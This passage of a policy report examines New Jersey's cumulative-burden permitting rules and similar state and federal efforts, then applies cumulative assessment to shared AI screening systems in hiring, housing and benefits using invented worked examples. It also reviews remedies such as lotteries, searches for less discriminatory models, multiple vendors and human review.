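Some of the 26 stressors, such as the lack of trees or open space, seem to have little to do with pollution. The court accepted them because the law's list of stressors is open-ended and the department had reasonable evidence for its choices. According to ENR, a construction trade publication, the department had cut an initial list of 60 stressors to 26 and could not estimate the cost of compliance.

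A new facility that cannot avoid a disproportionate impact can open only if it serves a compelling public interest, such as an essential health or safety need of the community. Under the most controversial rule, the department does not count jobs or other economic benefits toward that interest (McKillop, 2026, *New Jersey Appellate Division Affirms NJDEP Environmental Justice Rules*). Recyclers said the rules threatened their ability to work in the state, according to Waste Dive, but the court found that economic benefits could not exempt a business.

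The department counts unemployment as one of the 26 stressors but does not count new jobs as relief from it. However, almost any factory could promise jobs, so an exception for them would undo most of the rule, and the people who breathe the pollution might not get the jobs.

In July 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to review four parts of the rules. Antzoulis (2026), in *New Jersey Supreme Court to Review NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules*, describes the disputes:

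- **Empty neighbours.** The rules cover facilities in block groups with no residents if they border an overburdened community. Challengers say that a place without people cannot meet any of the law's three conditions. The department answers that a facility next door can affect residents as much as one in their midst.
- **Old facilities treated as new.** If a business was operating without a required approval when the rules took effect, the department classes it as new, so it can lose its permit. Recyclers say that a yard that has operated in the same way for decades is not new. The department does not want to give unlawful operators the protection the law reserves for existing facilities.
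- **Costly pollution controls.** New and expanded major sources of air pollution in these communities may have to install the most effective controls available, even if cheaper ones would satisfy the state's ordinary standard. An applicant can reject a control for technical reasons, or because of its energy use or environmental side effects, but not because of its price.
- **The online map.** The department published its mapping tool as guidance, without the public consultation that a formal rule requires. Challengers say it works as a rule, since the department told applicants in March 2026 that they must use its updated data.

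The rules stay in force during the appeal. Even if the challengers win on all four points, the department could still count cumulative stressors and refuse permits for new facilities, because the rest of the rules are not under review.

### Other states and the federal government

A 2022 New York law that took effect at the end of 2024 goes further than New Jersey's by requiring the state to refuse some permit renewals, as well as new projects, if they would significantly increase a disadvantaged community's disproportionate pollution burden. The state identifies these communities using environmental, health and economic indicators, so a wealthy area does not qualify simply because of its residents' race.

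Minnesota's 2023 law is narrower than New Jersey's, covering air permits in and near certain communities around Minneapolis and St Paul, and in Duluth and Rochester. The state can approve a facility despite a harmful cumulative impact if there is a compelling public interest and the operator signs an agreement to benefit the community. Massachusetts has required applicants for some air permits near such communities to analyse cumulative impacts since 2024, but its rule has no equivalent of New Jersey's mandatory refusal.

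The federal government never issued a binding rule on cumulative burden. In November 2024 the EPA published a draft *Interim Framework for Advancing Consideration of Cumulative Impacts*, which set out principles for its own decisions, such as focusing on disproportionate burdens and acting on the data available. The agency accepted public comments until February 2025 and received 92, one of which represented nearly 3,000 similar letters, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unfinished Business* (2026). The EPA has not responded to the comments or announced any plan to.

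The EPA has also ended much of the work around the framework. It abolished its environmental justice advisory council in March 2025, and in November it told the National Academies to stop work on a report it had commissioned on the science of cumulative assessment, so the version available then became final. Bogardus (2026) reports in *EPA to trim environmental justice rules* that the agency sent the White House a proposal in August 2026 to rescind parts of its nondiscrimination rules. The proposal fits the wider federal retreat from disparate impact under Title VI. A federal court had already barred the EPA from enforcing disparate-impact or cumulative-impact requirements under Title VI in Louisiana.

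Yet the framework remains on the EPA's website. The agency's *Cumulative Impacts* page, updated in September 2026, still links to it for readers who want to know how the EPA considers cumulative impacts. The agency has neither finished the framework nor formally withdrawn it, so in practice cumulative burden affects permits only in states with their own laws.

### How far the scores can be trusted

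The best test of a burden index would be whether people in high-scoring places have worse health than their age and other circumstances predict. CalEnviroScreen is hard to test this way because its score already includes asthma, heart disease and low birth weight. August and colleagues treat these conditions as signs of sensitivity to pollution, but acknowledge that pollution probably helps cause them. A factory that gives people asthma can therefore raise both the pollution score and the population score, which OEHHA multiplies together.

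California also has no statewide data on how much pollution people take in. OEHHA infers it from factory releases, concentrations in air or water, and distance to hazards. At the National Academies workshop, the economist Janet Currie noted that large areas of the United States have no official monitors for fine particles, including some that researchers estimate are highly polluted. OEHHA fills such gaps with estimates from satellite data.

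Different indexes can rate the same places differently. In *Cumulative Impacts in Environmental Justice*, Bakkensen, Benitez and fellows of the research institute Resources for the Future compared two existing national indexes and found them only moderately correlated. Moderately correlated indexes can differ a lot in which places qualify. If two indexes had bell-shaped scores and a correlation of 0.6, and each selected its top quarter of places, only about 54% of the places one index selected would also be selected by the other.

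Bakkensen and Benitez also found that both indexes tracked low income more closely than the share of non-White residents. Non-White and low-income neighbourhoods tended to have several environmental burdens and social stressors, though the link with natural disaster risk was weaker. An agency that replaced New Jersey's racial threshold with an index of this kind would probably protect some different communities, even unintentionally.

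The ranking of tracts also depends on how an index combines its scores. Suppose tract X scores 9 for pollution and 3 for population, and tract Y scores 6 and 5. Multiplying the scores ranks Y first, 30 to 27, while adding them ranks X first, 12 to 11. Neither method is obviously wrong, because the evidence that poverty makes pollution more harmful does not show that harm is exactly proportional to the product of the two scores.

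In *Cumulative Burden and Uncertainty in Environmental Justice Screening*, Feldmeyer and Tate (2026) examine how much the method of combining burdens matters by comparing indexes that add them, multiply them, or count those above a threshold. They also examine sampling error, since the income and language figures for small areas come from surveys. Suppose a survey estimates that 38% of households in a New Jersey block group have low incomes, with a margin of error of 12 points at the 90% confidence level. The chance that the true figure is below the 35% threshold is then roughly one in three, so a community could gain or lose its protection because of which households answered the survey. Feldmeyer and Tate expect classifications to be least stable near such thresholds.

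Updates to an index can also change who qualifies. The *CalEnviroScreen Comparison Analysis* from the Metropolitan Transportation Commission, the San Francisco Bay Area's transport planning agency, notes that technical refinements in version 5.0 can change which tracts fall in the top quarter. People in San Francisco's Bayview-Hunters Point neighbourhood objected when its scores fell, and OEHHA (2026) re-examined the data in response. CalEPA proposes to let tracts keep the disadvantaged status they received in 2022, which would protect communities from losing money because of a change in method.

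August and colleagues acknowledge that the tool is sensitive to choices about data and indicators, and that critics fear it could exclude vulnerable communities or allow political manipulation. They respond by keeping the method simple and public so that anyone can check it. This makes questionable choices easier to find, but it does not help OEHHA determine which choice is right.

These weaknesses matter most near the cutoff. A tract like the one in Parlier, with bad water, heavy pesticide use, high rates of illness and extreme poverty, would rank high under almost any reasonable formula. The evidence is therefore good enough for deciding where to look first or spend more. It is weaker support for treating places just above the cutoff differently from places just below it, especially if the result is that a business cannot open.

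### Whether permits or exposures have changed

It is easier to show that cumulative assessments have redirected money than that they have reduced pollution. The $9.2 billion in California measures spending. CalEnviroScreen cannot be used to measure what that spending achieved, because its data and methods change between versions and its percentiles would stay the same if every tract improved equally. Commenters on the EPA's framework asked agencies to tie assessments to decisions and to track whether conditions improve, according to an analysis by the Union of Concerned Scientists. In *Cumulative Impacts* (2026), Morris Collin, a former EPA adviser who co-wrote that analysis, argues that agencies should judge the method by measurable improvements in people's lives.

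The clearest evidence of reduced exposure comes from ordinary pollution control. Currie described research that combined census records with estimates of fine particle pollution across the United States. Black Americans breathed more polluted air than White Americans throughout 2000 to 2015, but the gap narrowed. Stronger enforcement of the Clean Air Act explained over 60% of the narrowing, and exposure fell steeply between 2005 and 2009. Regulators achieved this by enforcing limits on a single kind of pollutant, without a cumulative index.

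Currie's other examples also involved particular sources of pollution. When electronic tolls reduced queues of idling cars in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, rates of premature birth and low birth weight near toll plazas fell by about 10%. Cleaning up toxic waste sites was also associated with healthier births nearby. Currie argued that almost any measure that removes such pollutants will help poor people and people of colour most, because they are more likely to be exposed.

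That is a serious challenge to cumulative assessment, since a uniform limit may achieve much of the same result at less administrative cost. The challenge is weaker for a neighbourhood where every source already complies, like the one with ten factories. Stricter enforcement would change nothing there, so a regulator would have to tighten the limit for every factory in the state or consider how many factories the neighbourhood already has.

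## A cumulative-burden assessment of a shared AI rule

Researchers have already carried the idea of cumulative burden beyond pollution, into audits of algorithms and into British welfare policy.

Rakova and Dobbe (2023), in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, adapt the methods of environmental justice, the movement concerned with who bears pollution, to the auditing of algorithms. They offer auditors a table of questions instead of a score. The questions include whether a system affects people's access to water, food or energy, and how much power affected communities have to shape the audit. They also recommend that auditors listen to a wider range of people and study a system's effects where organisations use it, and that anyone the system harms have a way to contest it.

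Much of this framework concerns the environmental impact of computing, and it has no method for combining several small burdens into a total. It would help an assessor find out which burdens matter to the people who live with them, which a purely numerical index can miss. But it would not make a company carry out an audit. Rakova and Dobbe cite a survey of 189 people who lead or work on algorithm audits, who said their biggest problems were lack of buy-in and enforcement.

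### How British researchers added up tax and benefit changes

After 2010, British governments changed many taxes and benefits in quick succession. Meers (2022), in *The ‘cumulative impact’ problem in social welfare*, counts 19 separate equality assessments for the Welfare Reform Act 2012, each covering one measure in isolation. Ministers refused to assess the combined effect, saying that the result would depend on too many variables to be meaningful. They also argued that a total would obscure the effects of individual policies, but Meers replies that a government can publish both.

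The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality watchdog, had the economists Jonathan Portes and Howard Reed calculate the total anyway. They used a *microsimulation*, a model that applies tax and benefit rules to each household in a national survey to estimate its income with and without the changes. Researchers can then average the difference for any group with enough households in the survey.

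The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *1.5 million extra children in poverty by 2021/22* summarises the results, published in March 2018. Bangladeshi households would lose about £4,400 a year by 2021/22, and White households £500 to £600. Women would lose about £400 on average and men £30. The reforms also hit poorer people hardest. Reed (2020), in *The Distributional Impact of Tax and Social Security Reforms in the UK*, estimates that the poorest fifth of households lose about 10% of net income on average and the richest three-tenths roughly nothing.

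Even when all losses are measured in pounds, the group that seems worst off can depend on whether we compare the amounts or the shares of income lost. Households with a disabled adult and a disabled child would lose over £6,500 a year, about 13% of their income. Lone parents would lose less, £5,250, but this would be nearly a fifth of their income.

The government was not persuaded, and in October 2018 the Treasury minister Elizabeth Truss said that the full effect of public spending on disabled people could not be reliably modelled, because it includes services such as health and transport as well as cash, according to Parallel Parliament's *Disability* (2018). That objection does not apply to the cash model, and in the same year the Equality and Human Rights Commission's *New EHRC Report* announced a second study extending the projections to public services. According to the UK Government's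 *The UK's 2019 response to select concluding observations of the UN Committee* (2019), ministers were still looking at how to do such analysis by protected characteristic.

Portes and Reed could do this work without the government's help because tax and benefit rules are public, and anyone with household survey data can apply them. A vendor's screening model is usually secret, so only the vendor can run it on a sample of people, as Pymetrics did when it put the same applicants through 495 of its models.

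### Three rules that each pass the four-fifths test

Suppose there are two groups of 100,000 people, and in one year each person goes through ten job screenings and four rental screenings and makes one claim for benefits. All the figures are invented. An adverse decision is a rejected application or a refused claim.

| | Decisions per person | Adverse rate, group A | Adverse rate, group B | Impact ratio | Expected adverse decisions, A | Expected adverse decisions, B |
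|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 10 | 40% | 50% | 0.83 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Rentals | 4 | 20% | 32% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| Benefits | 1 | 5% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Total | 15 | | | | 4.85 | 6.38 |

An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule to each system would flag none of them, but a member of group B can expect 6.38 adverse decisions a year, about 32% more than the 4.85 for a member of group A.

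Whether that total passes a four-fifths test depends on whether the assessor counts favourable or adverse decisions. A member of group A gets 10.15 favourable decisions on average and a member of group B gets 8.62, a ratio of 0.85, which passes. Dividing A's adverse decisions by B's gives 0.76, which looks like a failure. The problem is clearest in the benefits system, which has the best impact ratio of the three but refuses members of group B twice as often as members of group A.

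The total number of rejections is also the same whether ten people are each rejected once or one person is rejected ten times. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the harm has a threshold, because being refused one job does not take away a person's freedom to choose an occupation, but being refused every job does. On this view, the assessor should count the people who are refused every job.

Suppose all decision-makers within a domain use the same rule, so that an applicant rejected by one landlord is rejected by all four. The count then depends on whether the three domains reject the same people. The table compares the case where rejections in the three domains are independent with the case where they overlap as much as possible. In the second case, everyone refused benefits is also rejected by every landlord, and everyone rejected by every landlord is also rejected by every employer.

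| Number of domains a person is shut out of | A, independent domains (per 100,000) | B, independent domains | B divided by A | A, same people | B, same people | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 54,400 | 69,400 | 1.3 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 1.25 |
| At least two | 10,200 | 21,000 | 2.1 | 20,000 | 32,000 | 1.6 |
| All three | 400 | 1,600 | 4.0 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2.0 |

If rejections in the three domains are independent, 0.4% of group A and 1.6% of group B are rejected in all three, a fourfold gap. If the rejections fall on the same people, the figures are 5% and 10%. Overlap lowers the ratio between the groups but raises the number of people rejected in every domain, as in the ten-employer example, and the impact ratios do not change.

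Real systems probably fall between these cases, because one rule's outcome can become another's input. Meers divides cumulative impact into effects that add together, effects of one policy on another, and effects that build up over time. As an example of the second kind, a cap on total benefits in Britain cancelled a 2020 rise in housing support for many households. With AI rules, someone who cannot find work may fail a landlord's income check. Suppose landlords reject 54% of the group B members whom employers have shut out and 10% of the others. Landlords would still reject 32% of the group overall, so an audit of the rental system would find no change. But 27% of the group could get neither a job nor a rental home through these systems, compared with 16% if the domains were independent.

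### How weights and thresholds change the verdict

An assessor must decide how much each kind of harm matters. Most people would think losing benefits is worse than failing one job screening, and that a rejection is worse for someone with no savings. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 10% of group A and 30% of group B have no savings, and that within each group, having no savings is unrelated to being rejected. Suppose also that the assessor calls a burden disproportionate if group B's is more than 1.5 times group A's.

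| How the assessor measures the burden | Group A | Group B | B divided by A | Disproportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adverse decision counts as 1 | 4.85 | 6.38 | 1.32 | No |
| A refused tenancy counts as 3 and a refused benefits claim as 10 | 6.90 | 9.84 | 1.43 | No |
| Each adverse decision counts as 1, or as 2 for people without savings | 5.34 | 8.29 | 1.55 | Yes |
| Both adjustments | 7.59 | 12.79 | 1.69 | Yes |
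| Share shut out of all three domains, if the domains are independent | 0.4% | 1.6% | 4.0 | Yes |
| Share shut out of all three domains, if they reject the same people | 5% | 10% | 2.0 | Yes |

The threshold matters as much as the weights. At 1.25, every row would count as disproportionate. At 3, only the row with independent domains would, although it shuts out far fewer people than the last row. If the assessor instead asked whether the gap was more than two percentage points, the last row would fail and the one above it would pass. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) argues that designers of a fairness measure must justify the point at which a difference stops being trivial in its context. Borrowing 0.8 from employment law would not provide that justification, because that threshold was designed for one selection process at a time.

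Another defect of a threshold based only on the ratio between groups is that the operators of the three systems could meet it by rejecting more members of group A. Rejecting more people would not help them meet a limit on the share of people shut out altogether, such as one in 1,000. Both groups exceed that limit in both cases, and it would also protect the 400 members of group A.

Group B has a higher adverse rate than group A in every domain, so it is worse off however the domains are weighted. B's rate is 1.25 times A's for jobs, 1.6 times for rentals and twice as high for benefits, so the ratio for the weighted total is between 1.25 and 2, before any allowance for savings. The assessor could publish this range instead of defending one set of weights.

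When the systems favour different groups, the weights can decide which group is worse off. If landlords rejected only 10% of group B, its simple total would still be higher than A's, at 5.5 against 4.85. But if a refused tenancy counted as three job rejections, A would be worse off, at 6.45 against 6.3. In a case like that, which group bears the greater burden depends on how bad it is to be refused a home compared with a job.

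### What data the assessment needs

The expected number of adverse decisions is the easiest figure to obtain. Calculating it requires each group's selection rate in each system and the number of times people go through that system. Operators can work out their own rates if they know which groups their applicants belong to, and an outsider can combine the figures without learning anything about individuals.

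It is much harder to find out how many people are shut out of every domain, because the separate rates don't show how the rejections overlap. With the rates in the example, the share of group B rejected in all three domains could be anywhere from zero to 10%. The assessor therefore needs records that follow the same person from one system to the next.

| What the assessor needs | Who is likely to hold it | What is missing |
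|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of each job screening | Vendors, and employers for their own applicants | Applications made through other vendors |
| Outcomes of each rental screening | Screening companies and landlords | A link to the same person's job applications |
| Outcomes of benefits claims | The public agency | A link to decisions in the private sector |
| Each person's race, age or disability | Some employers and agencies, where people choose to state it | Most applicants' answers, in the Pymetrics records |
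| Savings, health and dependants | Surveys and some agencies | A link to any of the decisions |

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* explains the limits of each common research method. Studies of one employer cannot show whether a rejection there predicts a rejection elsewhere. Field experiments with invented applicants cannot show how the employer reached its decision, and tests of a model before release cannot show what happened when employers used it. The Pymetrics researchers could follow people between employers because the vendor gave every applicant a unique identifier, but no identifier covers job, rental and benefits decisions.

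An assessor could get round this by adapting the British method: recruit a panel of volunteers, collect whatever information each system uses, and have every operator run its rule on the same people. The panel would have to be large. With 500 people from each group and independent domains, about two members of group A and eight of group B would be expected to lose everything, and a difference that small could be due to chance. With 5,000 from each group, the expected numbers would be 20 and 80, which would be convincing. A panel would also miss effects that pass from one system to another over time, unless the assessor returned to the same people later.

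Official surveys have the same difficulty with small groups. NIHRC (2019), the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission's follow-up to the British study, could not analyse the reforms' effect by ethnicity because the survey included too few people from ethnic minorities. It also could not break down the effect of changes in taxes such as VAT by disability, because the household spending survey lacked suitable questions about disability.

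The Northern Irish researchers also used their model to test eight payments they had designed to offset the cuts. They estimated that the payments would cost £186 million a year and reduce the average loss from social security reforms from £825 to £575. An assessor who could run the three AI rules on a panel could likewise test a proposed change before anybody adopted it.

### People move, and air does not

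Like the ten factories, the operators in the example can each stay within their limits while the same people bear the total burden. The comparison with pollution is less useful for deciding where the assessor should look.

People in a neighbourhood breathe much the same air, so California can give the whole neighbourhood one score. But applicants screened by the same hiring program may live anywhere, and neighbours may apply to different employers. Rakova and Dobbe's emphasis on place therefore suits benefits offices and landlords, which serve particular areas, better than it suits online recruitment.

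For a national program, it makes more sense to assess burdens by faulty rule than by place. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to a precedent in financial regulation. Under rules made for the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks and other financial firms must combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause, even if each is minor. AI incident rules generally apply to each incident separately, and California's SB 53 refers to "a single incident". Combining decisions by model would reveal a fault that one vendor had spread among its clients, but it would not identify people rejected by a hiring model, a rental model and a benefits model, each for a different reason.

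People can also change their own exposure, which complicates the count. The example assumes that everyone applies for ten jobs. If applicants instead stopped at their first success, and each employer used an independent rule, members of group A would average about 0.67 rejections and members of group B 1.0. The ratio would be 1.5 instead of 1.25, even though the employers' rates had not changed. A group that has stopped applying because it expects to fail would have no rejections, so the assessment would wrongly show no burden.

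Rejections also don't add up the way pollution does. In the neighbourhood with ten factories, closing one would reduce the added particles from 9 micrograms to 8.1. But if one of ten employers replaced a shared rule with an independent one that rejected the same share of applicants, the share of group B rejected by all ten would fall from 50% to 25%. An index that averages burdens, as environmental ones do, is a poor model for exclusion because it understates the effect of a single alternative.

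If the number of jobs is fixed, reducing group B's burden from job screening increases someone else's, whereas cleaner air in one neighbourhood need not make another's dirtier. Reducing wrongful refusals of benefits does not usually shift the burden to others either. A single score for jobs and benefits would hide this difference, so the assessor should also report them separately.

### Nobody has to ask permission

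A cumulative assessment has the most force in New Jersey because a new factory needs a permit, which the state can refuse. An employer can usually turn on a screening program without a regulator's approval, and the vendor can change the model afterwards. The British minister's complaint that a cumulative assessment would soon be out of date therefore applies more strongly to AI than it did to benefits, although a test is much easier to rerun once the panel and the access exist.

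The three systems in the example also have no common regulator. In 2010 the Fawcett Society, a British women's rights charity, went to court because the government had not assessed the combined effect of its budget on women and men. According to Meers, the charity calculated that £5.7 billion of the £8.1 billion in cuts fell on women. The High Court refused to let the case proceed, partly because a budget involves so many decisions, made for so many purposes, that assessing it as a whole would be particularly difficult. Meers argues that this reasoning does not protect a single department from a similar challenge when it introduces a package of related measures. But it would protect employers, landlords and agencies that have never coordinated.

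Cumulative assessments are most likely to start with public bodies. Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires these bodies to consider how a decision would affect protected groups before making it. In *Bridges* (2020), a case about police use of facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that this duty includes taking reasonable steps to look for effects they do not yet know about. If Meers is right, a benefits agency that bought three AI systems at once might therefore have to examine how they interact. But the duty is procedural, so an agency could properly consider a heavy burden and still go ahead.

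The position paper *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) calls for AI safety assessments to cover recurring decisions and connected deployments. It also warns against assuming that repeated use of AI is harmful. A shared rule might replace human decisions that burdened group B more, so an assessment would need to compare the rule with what people did before, much as Portes and Reed compared incomes with and without the reforms.

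### Measuring by race without deciding by race

New Jersey counts a community's share of minority residents when it decides which places get extra protection. US courts apply their strictest test to government decisions that classify people by race, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions. A similar racial threshold for AI systems would invite a legal challenge. None of the four disputes in the case now before the New Jersey Supreme Court concerns the racial criterion, so the ruling is unlikely to settle whether such a criterion is lawful.

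An assessor can avoid much of this problem by using race to find a disparity but not to decide who gets help. Suppose an agency offered a human review to everyone shut out of all three domains. If the domains were independent, 2,000 people would be eligible, and 1,600 of them (80%) would be members of group B. If the domains rejected the same people, 15,000 would be eligible, and 10,000 of them (67%) would be members of group B. In both cases, most of the help would go to the more burdened group without any official considering a person's race, and members of group A who were shut out of all three domains would get it too.

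The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel might still object if it thought the real purpose was to alter the racial balance. But the agency would have an independent reason to help people who have been refused everywhere, which makes the policy easier to defend than one designed to close a gap between groups.

The assessment would still need data on race even if the trigger left race out, as California's index does, because without the data nobody could discover that group B was four times as likely to be shut out. Officials would also still have to set the weights, and people in the two groups might disagree about whether losing a home is three times as bad as losing a job.

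## Remedies and the evidence for them

Researchers have tested several remedies on real data, but hardly any on a system in use.

### Lotteries near the cutoff

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson propose giving some of the places (half, in one example) to the top scorers as usual. The rest would go by lottery to people close to the cutoff on either side, with better odds for higher scores. They restrict the lottery because of an objection they adapt from the philosopher Brad Hooker, that it would be very unfair if a patient with a 1% chance of survival won a kidney over one with a 99% chance.

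In a hypothetical case, five employers use one program to rank the same 100 applicants, and each can interview 20. Of the ten highest-ranked applicants, 90% are qualified, as are 70% of the next ten and 60% of the ten after that. Without a lottery, every employer interviews the same top 20. With a lottery, each employer interviews the top ten and draws ten more from those ranked 11th to 30th, with equal odds for simplicity.

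| | Qualified people among each employer's 20 | Applicants with at least one interview | Qualified applicants with at least one interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lottery | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| Each employer draws separately | 15.5 | 29.4 | 21.6 |
| The vendor draws once for all five | 15.5 | 20 | 15.5 |

Each person in the lottery has an even chance at each employer, so only one in 32 is rejected by all five. Each employer interviews half a qualified person fewer on average, but between five and six more qualified people get an interview with at least one employer. The employers have to draw separately. If the vendor draws once and sends them all the result, each employer still interviews half a qualified person fewer on average, and anyone who loses the draw is rejected by all five.

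The lottery does nothing for the 70 people ranked below 30th, so it would help a group that the program marks down slightly but not one that it marks down heavily. The lottery also adds no jobs, so the gain is in who gets considered.

Jain, Creel and Wilson simulated employers whose estimates of each applicant differed slightly. In one case, a lottery that lowered expected quality by about 2% for each employer cut systemic rejection by more than 20% when there were at least three employers. They also used Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people to simulate choosing a quarter of them for job-search help. About 63% of the people with the highest predicted risk stayed unemployed for at least a year, compared with 44% of everyone. Giving half the places by lottery near the cutoff lowered the 63% by only 0.8%, because the predictions don't separate people with similar scores well.

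A lottery can also be focused on the people whose predictions are least certain. The researchers trained 11 models on different halves of the data and gave a place to everyone all 11 selected. Everyone else had odds equal to the share of models that selected them. With one type of model, this allocated 32% of the places by lottery with a loss of 0.2%, compared with 0.6% for an equally large lottery among people near the cutoff.

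Some schools have used lotteries for admissions, and hospitals have used them for scarce COVID-19 treatments. The evidence that lotteries reduce systemic rejection comes only from simulations.

### Searching for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap

A lottery doesn't change the ranking, but a developer can also look for a better one. Two models can each be right about 80% of people but make mistakes about different people, so one may select people from two groups at much more equal rates than the other. Computer scientists call this *model multiplicity*. It arises partly because training involves chance, for example in the order of the data.

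*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies should have to make this search before using a model to make decisions about jobs, housing or credit. A rejected applicant has no access to the data or the training process, but a developer already compares many versions of a model to find the most accurate. Measuring the gap in outcomes between groups at the same time would add little cost. Under the 1978 Guidelines, which the EEOC plans to rescind, employers are already expected to look for less discriminatory alternatives when they validate a test.

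One real example is Upstart, a lending company that uses machine learning and agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than White ones. It then tried different combinations of the model's inputs and settings, and found several alternatives with smaller gaps whose performance was within the margin of uncertainty for Upstart's own model. Upstart replied that the monitor's approach would reduce accuracy unacceptably, and declined to adopt it. The process took nearly two years, during which Upstart changed its model. The case is good evidence that such alternatives exist, but not that companies will adopt them voluntarily.

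An alternative that looks better on old data may not be better for new applicants. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives the extreme example of a rule that accepts exactly the qualified people in one dataset and everyone in another. Such a rule would have perfect accuracy on the first and no gap between groups on the second, but it would be useless. Developers therefore need to test alternatives on data they have not used in the search. When Laufer and colleagues retrained a model up to 100 times on census data and kept the version with the smallest gap, the gap also shrank on unseen data, and accuracy did not fall.

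Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the *least* discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. But they show that a developer with full information about the population can efficiently find a model as close to the least discriminatory one as it likes. NP-hardness is therefore a weak reason for not looking for a less discriminatory model.

A developer searching for a less discriminatory model still has to decide when to stop training new ones. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) compare the cost of training another model with the expected reduction in the gap between groups. If a training run costs $100 and the company values a one-point reduction at $10,000, it should stop when the expected gain falls below 0.01 points. Their method uses the models trained so far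 to estimate an upper limit on that gain, which could help a company show a court that it had searched enough. On public credit and housing data, the gain from each new model was hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten.

Retraining the same kind of model has limits. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a care-management programme using data modelled on the hospital records that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The simulation used four methods to produce many models of nearly equal accuracy, and each model chose 250 of 1,000 patients. About 320 patients qualified because they would have at least two chronic illnesses the following year.

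Depending on the method, every model passed over the same 10% to 30% of the qualified patients. Any single model passed over about 31%, so at the upper end of that range, nearly everyone missed by one model was missed by all. Two randomly chosen selections agreed about a patient roughly 95% of the time, whereas selections that were equally useful to the hospital but otherwise random would have agreed about 75% of the time.

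The selected Black patients also remained sicker than the selected White ones, with at least 1.1 times as many chronic illnesses in every selection the models produced. An equally useful selection that took the sickest qualified patients first would have had a ratio of about 0.9, but no hospital could make it in advance because it depends on who later turned out to be ill. The comparison is still informative because every model gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients. Retraining cannot remove a bias that comes from the data, so the developer would have to collect better data or, as with the hospital's cost-based risk score, predict something else.

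In the same simulations, the share of selected patients who were qualified fell by about 1% when the last quarter of the places were assigned by lottery. The lottery did better than all four methods in nine of the 12 comparisons of fairness and variety.

### Buying from different vendors

Hedden and Raghavan note that Creel and Hellman have proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a sector of hiring or lending. Such a law would help most if different vendors' algorithms made unrelated mistakes, but different language models tend to favour the same groups and make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists likely causes, including overlapping training data and similar post-training. Switching suppliers does not remove either of these.

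In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, mixing models prevented most systemic rejection, but much more remained than if employers had chosen independently. Mixing models is therefore a reasonable remedy for arbitrary rejections, though it is a weak remedy for a bias that all the vendors share.

The number of vendors is a poor measure of diversity, because one company's models may disagree with each other more than two companies' models do. An organisation choosing a second vendor could instead run the same applicants through both systems. If each system rejects half the applicants and their decisions are independent, about 25% of applicants would be rejected by both. If 45% are rejected by both, the second system would accept few of the people the first one rejected. Requiring vendors to use different kinds of information would probably help more than requiring different vendors, because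 the Pymetrics models rejected many of the same people even when they weighted the same games differently.

Separate systems can also find people whom a shared one would overlook. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 users choosing in turn between two options of unknown quality. Each user picked the option with the better results so far. If the better option had an unlucky start, users could abandon it and never learn that it was better. This happened more often when all users shared one set of results than when groups each kept their own.

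A single algorithm could avoid this by favouring candidates it is uncertain about. Hedden and Raghavan cite a test on a Fortune 500 company's hiring data in which such an algorithm selected a more demographically diverse group than algorithms that picked the highest estimates. They doubt this approach would be popular, since each recruiter wants the best candidate now and much of the benefit of experimenting goes to other recruiters.

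### Human review and appeals

Applicants whom several employers have rejected could have a right to request a human review, or the vendor could arrange one automatically. Automatic review seems better for systemic rejection because applicants usually don't know that the same software rejected them each time, and it also reaches people who would not appeal.

Reviewing applicants who are rejected everywhere could take relatively little time. About 3,600 people who made four applications through Pymetrics over four years were rejected every time, and reviewing one application from each would take 600 hours at ten minutes per application. Reviewing everyone rejected twice would take much longer. Only the vendor can see an applicant's results across employers, so it would have to select the cases. The reviewer should probably not know why a case was selected, since four earlier rejections could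 look like evidence against the applicant.

It is uncertain whether reviewers would correct the software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* cites research on smaller pools of applicants in which recruiters shortlisted between 18% and 31% of people whom an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half, so recruiters evidently do override rankings when they read the applications. The paper also cites studies in which following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better or less conventional applicants, and another in which people who used such recommendations discriminated more than people who judged without them. The doctors who used the hospital risk score corrected little of its bias.

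A reviewer who sees only the software's score and the information behind it can hardly notice what the software missed. Review is more promising if it adds new information, such as a conversation or a work sample. Pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so letting people replay the games after repeated rejections would be an easy way to give a second chance to anyone who had a bad day. It would not help people whose usual way of playing gets low scores from the models.

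Human inconsistency is not a good substitute for a lottery either. Judges often disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions, but Jain, Creel and Wilson point out that these disagreements do not give people chances in proportion to their claims. Social biases can concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups.

### Oversight across employers

The Pymetrics researchers make four recommendations to governments, which mainly concern finding problems.

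They first recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position. Their own data are good evidence for this, since the pooled figures hid every position with adverse impact. The main weakness of testing each position is that many have too few applicants for a reliable test. An auditor could partly solve this by combining positions that use the same model for similar jobs.

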